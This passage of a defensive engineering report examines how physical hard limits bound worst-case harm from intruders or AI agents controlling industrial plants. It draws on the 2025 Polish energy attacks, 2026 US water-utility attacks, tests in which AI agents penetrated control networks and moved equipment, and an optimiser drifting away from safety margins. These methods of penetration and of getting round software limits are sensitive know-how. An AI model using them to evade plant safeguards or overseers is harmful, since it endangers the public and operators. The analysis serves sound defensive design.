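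Mechanical protection does not use a network. In the vessel example, engineers could add a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. In AIChE's table, it has the same failure rate as the relief valve, 1 in 100. If the two failed independently, the agent's chance of bursting the vessel would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Corrosion affecting both devices would make the real improvement smaller, as it would with several relief valves on one vessel.

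Engineers can find out where they need such devices by reviewing the hazard tables that plants already keep. For each hazard, they ask whether someone with full control of the software could both cause it and disable every safeguard. The reactor's table lists a dike around the reactor to contain an overflow, and no command can remove it. The table has no safeguard against overheating, which could cause an explosion and kill ten or more people. Engineers would usually add a safety instrumented system, which would satisfy ordinary LOPA but leave software as the only protection against the worst hazard on the list. Engineers using this review would instead add something physical, such as a rupture disc large enough for a runaway reaction.

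These reviews seem to be the best value among the remedies because they use existing documents and direct money to the hazards that have no physical backup. They can't find hazards that the original table missed, and they depend on reviewers knowing which devices contain software, which drawings don't always show.

### Costs and false trips

Physical protection costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and like the Aurora devices it can cause false trips. Both shutdowns at Petro Rabigh were false trips, since nothing was wrong with the refining process. Idaho National Laboratory describes the August shutdown as complete and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems very low. E&E News reports that the company's annual sales exceed $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so ten days without any production would cost about $250 million in sales. The lower figure makes more sense if,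 as E&E News reports, only part of the complex stopped.

Plant managers can weigh false trips against the accidents that a device would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rupture disc bursts needlessly once in 20 years and each stoppage costs $5 million, an average of $250,000 a year. A burst vessel would cost $1 billion, and the disc reduces the chance that an attack succeeds from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, saving an average of $9.9 million per attack. The disc then pays for itself if the company expects an attack more than about once in 40 years. If the accident would also kill people, the managers have reason to buy the disc even when attacks are much rarer.

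Ginter argues that engineered protection is often cheaper than the strictest level of conventional security, but gives no prices. The relative cost probably varies a great deal between plants, because engineers can design a relief valve into a new plant but may have to stop production to install one in an old plant.

Adler and Klaes raise the more serious objection that a shutdown at the wrong moment can itself be dangerous. They also note that simple protective measures often reduce a machine's performance or availability more than necessary. A safeguard that responds to the situation can avoid some of these losses, but it needs more complicated software, and possibly AI, whose reliability is harder to establish. I expect the simple device to be the better choice for a vessel that can safely cool down, but designers of a plant that powers a hospital also have to consider the harm from stopping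 it.

An agent could also cause shutdowns deliberately. If a safety system stops the plant whenever its processors produce different results, anyone who can cause a mismatch can halt production. The worst-case bound for lost production may be high even when the bound for an explosion is low, so the plant needs a separate way to limit downtime, such as spare controllers that staff can install quickly.

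Frequent false trips also make a real attack harder to recognise, because engineers who have seen many harmless shutdowns are more likely to blame the next one on faulty equipment. Schneider's specialists blamed faulty equipment for a shutdown in June 2017, while the intruders were still in the network.

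## Attacks on Polish power sites and American water utilities: what held

A refinery loses production when a safety system trips by mistake, but shutting down a heating plant or waterworks directly harms customers, who lose heat or water. Between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers stopped or disconnected dozens of such sites in Poland and the United States, yet most customers noticed little. The reasons varied from site to site and included luck.

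### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

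At each farm, the attackers targeted the substation that connects it to the grid. These substations are unstaffed, so the distribution company supervises them through a controller called a remote terminal unit. The attackers corrupted the units' software or deleted their files. The company lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the turbines and panels kept generating power because they could run without contact with the company.

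The attackers could have done more. CERT Polska says they had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Suppose each of *n* farms supplies *c* megawatts and the grid can absorb a sudden loss of *R* megawatts. The grid then stays stable as long as:

*n* × *c* ≤ *R*

If each farm produced 40 megawatts and the grid held 1,500 megawatts in reserve (both figures are invented), the grid could lose 37 farms at once but not 38. The small size of each farm is a physical limit, but it protects the grid only if nobody can access too many farms at once. According to CERT Polska, companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. An AI agent that maintains many farms would have similar access, so a designer would have to cap the number of farms per agent as well as the size of each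 farm.

At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays. A farm can still supply power without its relay, but it loses a safeguard against fire and equipment damage.

The attackers' methods also limited the damage. They seem to have automated part of the attack, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next addresses in that part of the network. A more persistent attacker, or an AI agent that retries after an error, might have disabled more devices.

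The large heat plant depended on a software limit. Its security software had placed decoy files on the computers and raised an alarm when something began to alter them. This halted the destruction of data on more than 100 machines, and a modified version of the malware failed later that day. The attackers still overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server.

### The second heat plant

Polish distribution companies typically require their communication with a farm's controller to pass through a serial link, a simple connection that carries a narrow range of messages. This makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to attack the company's network. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described how attackers got around the serial link at one wind farm. The farm's mobile router had the required link but also an ordinary network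 connection for administration, which the rules did not cover. The attackers used that connection to enter a private mobile network, where any device could contact any other, and reached a smaller heat plant serving 50,000 people.

At about 7 am on 29 December, the attackers stopped several of that plant's PLCs and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down. Starting at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

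CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response, but does not say how long homes would have stayed warm if the backups had failed, whether the attackers could have made the turbine damage itself, or what mechanical protection the turbine had. The worst case at this plant is therefore unknown. The plant's managers at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance, much as Schneider's specialists had blamed a mechanical fault at Petro Rabigh. The reset restored the plant quickly but also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder.

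### Ukraine, December 2015

The attackers who hit Ukraine's grid ten years earlier went further, opening breakers and cutting off supply. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the attack affected 250,000 people and that a similar one followed in 2016. Staff restored power in 2015 by going to the substations and operating the breakers by hand.

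Manual operation shortened that outage but did not prevent it, and it depended on old equipment. Ivanov, on a personal website, says that Ukraine still had manual backup controls, whereas many American utilities have replaced theirs with digital systems and some can no longer restore power without the control software. A survey of utilities would be better evidence, but the concern is reasonable. Crews also need working relays. If an attacker has disabled them, as in Poland, a crew may reconnect a line without protection against a fault.

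### American water utilities, summer 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Three days later, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states. The attackers reached controllers that utilities had left exposed to the internet, then changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses so that staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. At least one utility also found changes to its controllers' programs.

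SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports a later federal count of more than 100 exposed systems targeted in at least 12 states, with no significant disruption. The government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August, although many officials and researchers suspected Iran.

The best-documented case is Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant, leaving only the water in the tower. The city asked residents to use less water, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (McLaughlin, 2026).

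| Place | What failed | What limited the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant | Water in the tower; manual control of the pump |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Mobile links to two towers and several sewage lift stations | Crews who visited the sites and worked by hand |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Manual operation |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station | Unclear; the county issued a brief notice to boil water |
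| More than 26 other Minnesota systems | Not public | Not public |

A water tower is a good physical limit because water 30 metres above the taps supplies about 3 bar of pressure without electricity or software, and no command can lower the tower. But if each of Braham's residents uses 400 litres a day, the city needs 680,000 litres a day. A tower holding 340,000 litres (an invented figure) would run out in half a day, or in a full day if residents halved their use.

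News reports do not give the tower's real size or how full it was. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) says that Braham came within about 90 minutes of a boil-water notice, but does not explain the figure. It also cites a police memo, obtained by another outlet, as saying that the attackers meant to contaminate the water by lowering the pressure. That claim is second-hand, but the FBI and EPA do warn that untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure falls, and utilities reported effects to the FBI including pressure loss and flooding.

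Braham had a firmer limit on its chemical dosing. In *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems* (Carlson, 2026), the city administrator says that "you physically have to be in the plant" to change how fast the chemicals enter the water. This prevents anyone working remotely from changing the dose, and the attackers did not alter it.

Where a computer can change the chemical dose, the possible harm depends on the size of the equipment. aghuff argues in the personal blog *The Utility No One Is Watching* that pump capacity and the amount of chemical in the tank make mass poisoning implausible in a system that monitors its finished water. The argument is sound if the equipment is small. A pump that can deliver at most twice the normal dose limits the concentration to twice normal, as long as an interlock stops the pump when the water stops flowing. A tank that holds one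 day's supply limits the total amount of chemical that can be added. But many utilities may have bought larger pumps to allow for growth, and no public survey seems to show how much excess their pumps could deliver.

Another gap is that nobody has published which of the attacked water systems had relief valves or slow-opening valves, which could limit the pressure surges that break pipes. A Vermont water operator told McLaughlin that talking to security experts had made him consider whether a hacker could burst a pipe by varying the pressure. Routine repairs carry the same risk. After an ordinary loss of pressure near Minneapolis, a city manager quoted in the Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* said that crews had to restore pressure gradually to avoid breaking the mains.

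### What AI contributed

There is little evidence that AI played a part. For the Polish attacks, CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written one function in the malware used against the manufacturing company. The function was supposed to destroy files faster by overwriting only parts of them, but it was much slower than overwriting them completely.

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study Siemens controllers at American sites (WaterISAC, *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). According to Paganini's *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026), the warning also covers Siemens safety controllers. The warning does not show that AI helped with the July attacks, which the FBI had seen only on Rockwell controllers.

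In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), security specialists say that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment. That seems plausible, and it makes obscurity a weaker defence for small utilities. But the July attackers hardly needed AI, because the devices they got into were exposed and some had factory passwords. Laboratory tests are a better guide than these attacks to what an agent could do by itself.

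### Manual operation and isolation as procedural limits

In manual operation, people run the equipment directly, without the control computers. This requires hand switches or valves that bypass the PLC, gauges that do not depend on it, and enough trained staff nearby. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly the attacks affected each utility.

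How long a utility can run its plant by hand depends on staffing. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, put on extra staff while its automation was down, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). Braham has two people in its public works department. They were still running the plant by hand a week after the attack, the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports. Two people working 40-hour weeks can cover 80 of the week's 168 hours. That may be enough for a small plant that needs only a few visits a day, but not for one that needs constant attention.

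The water plant in Minot, North Dakota, ran on manual procedures for about 16 hours after an attack in March, as DysruptionHub (2026) reported. That is little evidence of how well manual procedures would work in a longer emergency, and staff who have never been through one may overestimate how long they could run a plant by hand.

The skill also fades when nobody uses it. Someone who ran a plant by hand for 20 years knows how far to turn a valve and how long the tower takes to respond, but a successor who has only watched a screen may have to learn this during an emergency. The FBI and EPA therefore tell utilities to practise manual operation and test it routinely. An AI agent that handles the routine work would speed up the loss of skill, because staff would get practice only when the agent failed. A useful drill would switch the agent off for a whole weekend, since a supervised hour on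 a weekday would not reveal a staff shortage.

Planned isolation means cutting a site's outside connections while it keeps working. This requires knowing every connection, and CISA (2026) warned water companies that suppliers and contractors may have installed unrecorded mobile modems. The site also needs clean backups, because it cannot download a replacement program while isolated, and a backup made after the intrusion may contain the attacker's changes.

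Some forms of isolation are weaker than they sound. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA recommended that utilities consider "isolated architectures", such as private mobile networks. Nine days later, CERT Polska showed that attackers had crossed such a network to reach the second heat plant. It advised plants to trust a private network they do not control no more than they trust the internet. Putting a PLC on a private network is still better than exposing it to the internet, but the protection depends on how someone else has configured the network.

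Isolation works differently against an AI agent. If the agent's model runs in a distant data centre, cutting the plant's internet connection removes the agent, and staff must then do its work. If the model runs on a computer inside the plant, cutting that connection leaves the agent in control. The plant would also need a switch, which the agent cannot operate, to disconnect that computer from the equipment.

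Federal guidance on manual operation and isolation may not change much by itself for a city like Braham, whose mayor says another employee or new security technology would strain the budget. Sabin recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

### When stopping is the harm

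Shutting off the furnace makes a refinery's heated vessel safe because the pressure falls, though the company loses money. A waterworks has no equivalent safe state. Stopping the pumps prevents a burst main, but if they stay off, taps and fire hydrants run dry and the pipes become contaminated.

The harm from a stoppage depends on how long it lasts compared with what is in store. If the store lasts for a time *T* and staff need a time *R* to restore service, customers go without for:

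*outage* = max(0, *R* − *T*)

The tower holds half a day's supply, so a two-hour repair causes no outage, but a three-day repair leaves people without water for 60 hours. The contamination risk lasts longer than the outage. After the ordinary pressure loss near Minneapolis, laboratory samples had to incubate for 16 to 18 hours before officials could tell residents the water was safe.

An agent with control of the software can lengthen *R* by locking the controllers, as the attackers did in Minnesota and Poland. It can shorten *T* only by draining the store first, as the intruder did with the batteries in the Baltavia exercise. A level alarm wired separately from the PLC would warn staff while there was still time to act. Larger tanks increase *T*, but water that stands too long loses its disinfectant, which limits how much a utility can store.

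Engineers can also have the equipment fall back to a simpler control instead of shutting off. A float switch in the tower could start the well pump when the level is low and stop it when the tower is full, without a computer. The pump would run even when electricity is expensive, and nobody could adjust it remotely, but the town would have water. If the switch takes over whenever the PLC stops or sends an impossible command, the worst an agent can do to the pump is make it run inefficiently. The treatment equipment would need a similar fallback, which is harder to build because the right dose varies with the water.

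Electricity grids can store relatively little power, so they rely on spare capacity elsewhere. According to Sabin, the *Telegraph* reported that a British power plant shut down for four days after a cyberattack that summer without affecting the national supply. A hospital or a town with a single supply has no such reserve. Designers there have to decide how many hours of lost service people can survive, then provide storage or a manual fallback for at least that long before giving an agent authority to shut anything down.

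## AI agents at industrial controls: attack tests and plants run within fixed limits

An AI agent can gain control of a plant's equipment by breaking in, as the attackers in Poland and Minnesota did, or because the owner connects it. Security companies tested break-ins by AI agents in laboratories during 2026. Owners had already connected AI systems to their equipment before then. Google let one adjust the cooling in its data centres in 2018, and a Japanese chemical plant later let one run a distillation column.

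### Agents as intruders

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, gave AI models eight attack scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes, even though the systems were unfamiliar to them. A utility that relies on a crew driving to the site would have responded far too late.

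Anthropic had seen similar persistence from Claude Sonnet 4, no longer one of its leading models, in a simulated attack in summer 2025. When a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, the model found another known bypass. A software limit gives little protection against such an agent if the limit can be bypassed in several ways.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a larger set of nearly 17,000 tests by the security company Frenos. In each of 2,520 of these tests, one of ten unnamed models had to write a complete attack plan. The model received an objective and information about a possible target, such as the software that monitors a water treatment process, and had to work out the steps to reach that objective.

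| Models tested by Frenos | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

These figures don't show whether a low-scoring model lacked the ability or refused to help. The top row matters most to a plant owner, because the attacker chooses the model. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have raised the scores. But Frenos tested only planning, and a complete plan may still fail in a real plant, for example because somebody rewired a pump years ago without updating the drawings.

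A report in September showed that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs in water systems and other industries, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026). This finding is more modest than Booz Allen's because it concerns help for a human attacker.

Booz Allen and Frenos both have a commercial interest in this subject. Frenos sells simulated attack testing for industrial sites, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. Booz Allen published an earlier study, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), in which a leading model carried out a full intrusion into a real network by itself. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covers both that study and a new Booz Allen security product. It also reports that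 Booz Allen's countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing.

Even if that figure is accurate, it describes likelihood. Suppose an agent that used to succeed in 90% of its attempts now succeeds in 4.5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.045)ⁿ

After 50 attempts, this is back to 90%. Repeated attacks on one plant are not really independent, and the owner may notice them. But an agent can easily keep trying, and Thomas notes that it does not need to eat or sleep. Sabin adds that even a failed attempt can disrupt industrial equipment, which may react badly to unexpected commands.

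### From reaching a machine to wrecking it

The headline results of these tests measure how far an agent got or how good its plan was, not how much harm it caused. "Moved equipment" could mean that a valve turned a few degrees or that a pump destroyed itself. To interpret Booz Allen's result, a plant owner would need to know whether the test equipment had relief valves, float switches or mechanical stops, and whether any of them operated. The reported figures aren't enough to determine this.

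A more informative test would run each scenario twice, first with only software protection and then with hard limits added. Testers would record the worst pressure, temperature or speed the agent produced in each run. If the agent met its objectives in both runs but the pressure never exceeded the relief valve's setting in the second, the valve worked as intended.

Real incidents also show that access alone is not enough to cause damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the result depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder misused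 the valves of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

The Frenos test suggests that AI models can supply some of this missing knowledge. Plants would then lose the unplanned protection of most intruders' ignorance. Hard limits work regardless of what an intruder knows. For example, liquid can wreck a refrigeration plant's gas compressors, so engineers can put a float switch in the vessel that feeds them and wire it to cut the motors' power when the liquid rises too high. Even an intruder who understands refrigeration perfectly can't override that switch through the plant's computers.

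### Google's cooling system

AI systems that owners install themselves have usually had much narrower authority. In August 2018, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then sent the data centre the combination it expected to use the least energy within the safety constraints.

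The system first discarded any action it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against constraints that the data centre's operators had written. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time and return to the conventional rules that had previously controlled the cooling.

The local check matters most for the worst case. It ran in software, but the AI ran in the cloud and sent settings to the site. As long as the connection accepted only settings, the AI could not rewrite the local constraints, so they were a hard limit for that AI. An engineer at the site could still have changed them.

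The energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google said it had deliberately kept the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and that this involved a trade-off with energy savings. An earlier version, which recommended actions for staff to carry out, had reduced cooling energy by up to 40%. The two systems' figures come from different periods and baselines, so the difference doesn't measure how much the limits reduced savings. In later trials with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies at two other sites, DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

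A data centre is also a relatively safe place to try this, because if the cooling fails, processors slow down and eventually shut themselves off at a fixed temperature. The worst outcome is mostly lost service and damaged equipment, which can be expensive but is less dangerous than a chemical release. The same two checks would be less reassuring at a plant where they were the only safeguards against the AI causing an explosion.

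### Yokogawa's distillation column

Distillation separates liquids that have different boiling points. Heat at the bottom of a tall column vaporises part of the mixture, and the components with lower boiling points collect near the top. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI system run a column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Experienced staff had previously adjusted this column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage it.

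The AI took over those adjustments. It had to keep the product pure and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible, even when the weather changed suddenly. Yokogawa had trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The training took place on a simulator of the plant, so the AI's early mistakes did not affect the real column.

The plant's owner adopted the system permanently in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40% less steam than manual control. Any automatic system that adjusted the valves more often than a person can might have achieved some of that saving, since the comparison was with manual control.

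Yokogawa's announcements have focused on these results. To calculate a worst-case bound, an outsider would also need to know how far and how quickly the AI could move each valve, and what would take over if the AI failed. A relief valve on such a column limits the pressure whatever the AI does, but it can't prevent the AI from ruining the product.

Google's and Yokogawa's systems are easier to bound than an agent that writes code or email, because they output only a set of numbers. Engineers can give each setting a minimum and maximum and simulate the extremes. With *k* settings there are 2ᵏ combinations of extremes, which is 16 for four valves but more than a billion for 30.

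The worst case may not be at either extreme of a setting, though. Methane burns in air only when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the mixture, so a valve that feeds methane into a chamber could be safe fully closed and fully open but dangerous halfway. The order and timing of changes also matter, so engineers need to understand the process as well as the list of settings.

### What authority language models have been given

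Language models appear to have little direct control over industrial equipment so far. A 2026 industry survey found that few organisations were using AI agents in live operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control such equipment, although nearly half of respondents had at least begun to evaluate agents formally. The findings were reported in a press release on Webull that quotes the head of BlastWave, a company that sells protection for OT systems.

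Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain jointly wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. They say that plants typically use predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment, to spot faults or predict when it needs maintenance, and language models in business systems, where the models may analyse data exported from the plant.

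An agent can have considerable authority without controlling equipment directly. The agencies expect suppliers to offer more devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control". An agent that writes a PLC's program determines how a valve will behave once an engineer loads that program. An engineer who approves code without fully understanding it has in effect given the agent authority over everything the PLC can do.

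The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, where safety means preventing physical harm such as injuries and damage. Their reason is that AI can invent plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input may not produce the same output each time. Such inconsistency is a serious defect in a shutdown system, which has to respond the same way every time the pressure reaches its limit.

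The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies encourage owners to send plant data out to the AI so that it does not need a permanent connection into the plant's network. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

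These measures are sensible, and the guidance on data and fallbacks would reduce what an agent can do. Human approval is a procedural limit that works best for infrequent decisions. Google's cooling system sent instructions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person who spent two minutes checking each set would need 9.6 hours a day, and the later checks would probably be worse than the early ones. Google replaced that approval with automatic checks. For a fast process in a hazardous plant, a designer would need hard limits in place of human approval.

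The agencies' own worked example shows how easily a review can overlook the worst outcome. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the agencies list is that the company might replace equipment too early. A consequence-first review would also cover the case where the AI reports that a failing generator is healthy. The company could then lose the generator, unless a vibration switch stops it independently of the AI and limits the loss to some production.

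Suppliers have reasons to want more connection. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), an interview with the control-system supplier Siemens Energy, presents the case that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. Cybersecurity and connected data can conflict, because each new connection may give an intruder a way in. A one-way link resolves the conflict for an AI that only gives advice, but an AI that adjusts settings needs a connection back to the controls.

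### Keeping a fallback that works without AI

In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues worry that AI will be hard to remove later. They expect it to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

They also point out that the dependence is mutual. AI helps to manage the electricity grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and communications. Suppose a grid company relies on a remote agent to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout also cuts off the agent's data centre or its connection to the grid company, the agent will be unavailable when the company needs it. The restart procedure therefore has to work without the agent.

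An earlier paper by the same group covered the concentration of computing in a few large cloud companies. A similar concentration in AI could make separate plants fail together. If 40 utilities use the same model and an update introduces a fault, all 40 may make the same mistake in the same week. Each site's small size would then give much less protection, as with the Polish wind farms that shared passwords.

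Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. They want safeguards in place before changes become prohibitively expensive. AI may not follow the same course, but physical safeguards, at least, are usually cheaper to build in than to add later.

### Does the risk come from authority or capability?

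*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) offers a general rule for how much an AI may control. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, starts from the fact that a reactor responds to a change in temperature or contents the same way whether an operator, a software fault, an intruder or an AI caused it. Process safety engineers also assume that any controller, human or machine, will eventually be wrong, so they do not rely on the control system as the last protection against its own errors.

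Koelemij concludes from this that the danger lies in an AI's authority. An AI may be dangerous if it can change how a reactor runs, but understanding the reactor perfectly does not necessarily make it dangerous. Authority increases in stages, from planning and advice, through coordinating units and prioritising alarms, to changing setpoints and operating sequences. At each stage, the AI's decisions have a more direct physical effect.

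Koelemij would allow AI to advise, coordinate and optimise if people can monitor and override it. But Koelemij would never let it alter shutdown logic, change the settings at which a safety system trips, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. This is stricter than the joint guidance, which singles out language models, because it applies to all AI and even to conventional optimisation software.

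The attack tests expose a weakness in the claim that capability does not create risk. Booz Allen's models began with a foothold at the edge of a network and ended with control of equipment, using their capability to gain authority that nobody had given them. So an owner can't assume that an agent's authority is limited to what the permissions list contains. If a capable agent could get past a software restriction, a worst-case analysis has to include what it could reach beyond that restriction. Koelemij's distinction works much better when a hard limit enforces it, because even a more capable agent can't open a valve that has no motor.

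Koelemij acknowledges that advice is another difficult case. An AI that can only make recommendations may still influence which alarms operators take seriously or when they repair a pump. If operators accept nearly everything it recommends, it has much the same authority as an AI that acts directly, only with a delay.

The ban on touching trips may also be too strict in forbidding an AI to request a shutdown. An AI might notice an unusual pattern that suggests a leak before any fixed limit is reached. Engineers could wire the system so that the AI can request a shutdown but can't delay or prevent one, which would keep it from disabling the protection against an explosion. It could still cause needless shutdowns, so the owner would have to limit how often it could stop the plant, and engineers would have to confirm that the plant could be shut down safely at any moment.

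### Slow drift within the permitted range

Koelemij's most difficult example is an AI that makes many small, individually plausible changes that together use up the plant's safety margin. It might raise a setpoint slightly, postpone some maintenance and lower the priority of an alarm. An attacker could manipulate an AI into doing this, but it could also happen without one. Safety margins cost money, and an optimiser set to reduce costs will tend to use any margin that its constraints don't protect.

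A fixed trip handles the simplest form of drift. The refinery vessel from earlier can hold 40 bar, its relief valve opens at 38, and the PLC rejects any setpoint above 30. If the vessel normally runs at 25 bar and an agent raises this to 30 over several months, the agent has stayed within its range, and the valve still opens at 38 however many steps the agent took.

But staff have less time to respond. If a fault raises the pressure by 1 bar a minute, they have 13 minutes before the valve opens when the pressure starts at 25 bar, but only 8 when it starts at 30. If they need 10 minutes to correct the fault, the valve has to open every time at 30 bar. With two such faults a year and a valve that fails once in 100 demands, the vessel would burst about once in 50 years. At 25 bar, staff would have corrected most of these faults before the valve had to open.

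Drift can also defeat the valve without anyone touching it. The valve's setting assumes that the vessel can hold 40 bar, but steel weakens when it is hot enough, and corrosion makes it thinner. Suppose the agent may raise the operating temperature and postpone inspections, each within an approved range. These figures are invented:

| What the agent changes | Strength lost | Pressure the vessel can hold |
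|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bar | 40 bar |
| Temperature only | 1.5 bar | 38.5 bar |
| Inspection date only, while corrosion continues | 1 bar | 39 bar |
| Both | 2.5 bar | 37.5 bar |

Either change alone leaves the vessel strong enough for the valve to protect it. With both changes, the vessel bursts at 37.5 bar, before the valve opens at 38 bar. Real vessels have larger margins, but more things can reduce them.

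More generally, let *s* be the pressure the vessel could hold when new, *v* the valve's setting, and *dᵢ* the most strength that the agent can remove through its *i*th permitted change. If the losses simply add up, the valve protects the vessel only when:

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₖ* < *s* − *v*

In the example, the left side is 2.5 bar and the right side is 2 bar, so the condition fails. The combined loss may also be greater than the sum of the separate losses, since a higher temperature can speed up corrosion.

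Koelemij's ban on altering trips is necessary but not enough, since the agent in this example obeyed it completely. The ban needs to cover everything the trip setting assumes, which here includes the maximum temperature and the inspection date. Koelemij also recommends periodic reassessment and clear responsibility for changes. These procedural limits could catch the problem, but a reviewer who sees one reasonable request a month may approve all of them.

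Engineers can strengthen the protection by lowering the valve's setting to 37 bar, which increases the available margin to 3 and satisfies the condition. They can also fit a temperature switch wired to cut the furnace's fuel at the highest temperature the strength calculation allows. Corrosion is harder to limit with a device, so somebody other than the agent has to set the inspection dates and measure the thickness of the steel.

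As with MCAS, a limit on each change does not limit the total change. An agent that may raise a pressure setpoint by 2% a month, with no upper limit, can take it from 25 to 31.7 bar in a year.

A fixed range does not limit how often the agent can change a setting within it. An agent could switch a cooling compressor on and off all day at permitted temperatures and wear out the motor. A timer relay that enforces a minimum rest between starts prevents this, provided the agent can't adjust the timer.

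The engineers' work grows quickly with the number of settings an agent can adjust. Among 20 settings there are 190 pairs that might interact, and among 1,000 there are 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. Nobody will check that many pairs by hand, and a simulator may not include corrosion or wear. Limiting the agent to 20 settings that people have studied together may lose some of the energy savings, but it makes the worst-case calculation possible.

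## Robots built too slow or too weak to injure

The operating ranges for Google's cooling system and Yokogawa's column suited only those installations. Robots that work beside people can have more general limits, because researchers have measured how much force the human body tolerates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has turned these measurements into limits on how hard and how fast a robot may touch someone.

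### Measuring pain

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not properly cover robots working beside people, so ISO published a supplementary technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. It describes four ways for robots and people to share a workspace. The robot can stop when someone enters, move only when a person guides it by hand, slow down as people approach, or keep the force of any contact below a limit, which is called power and force limiting.

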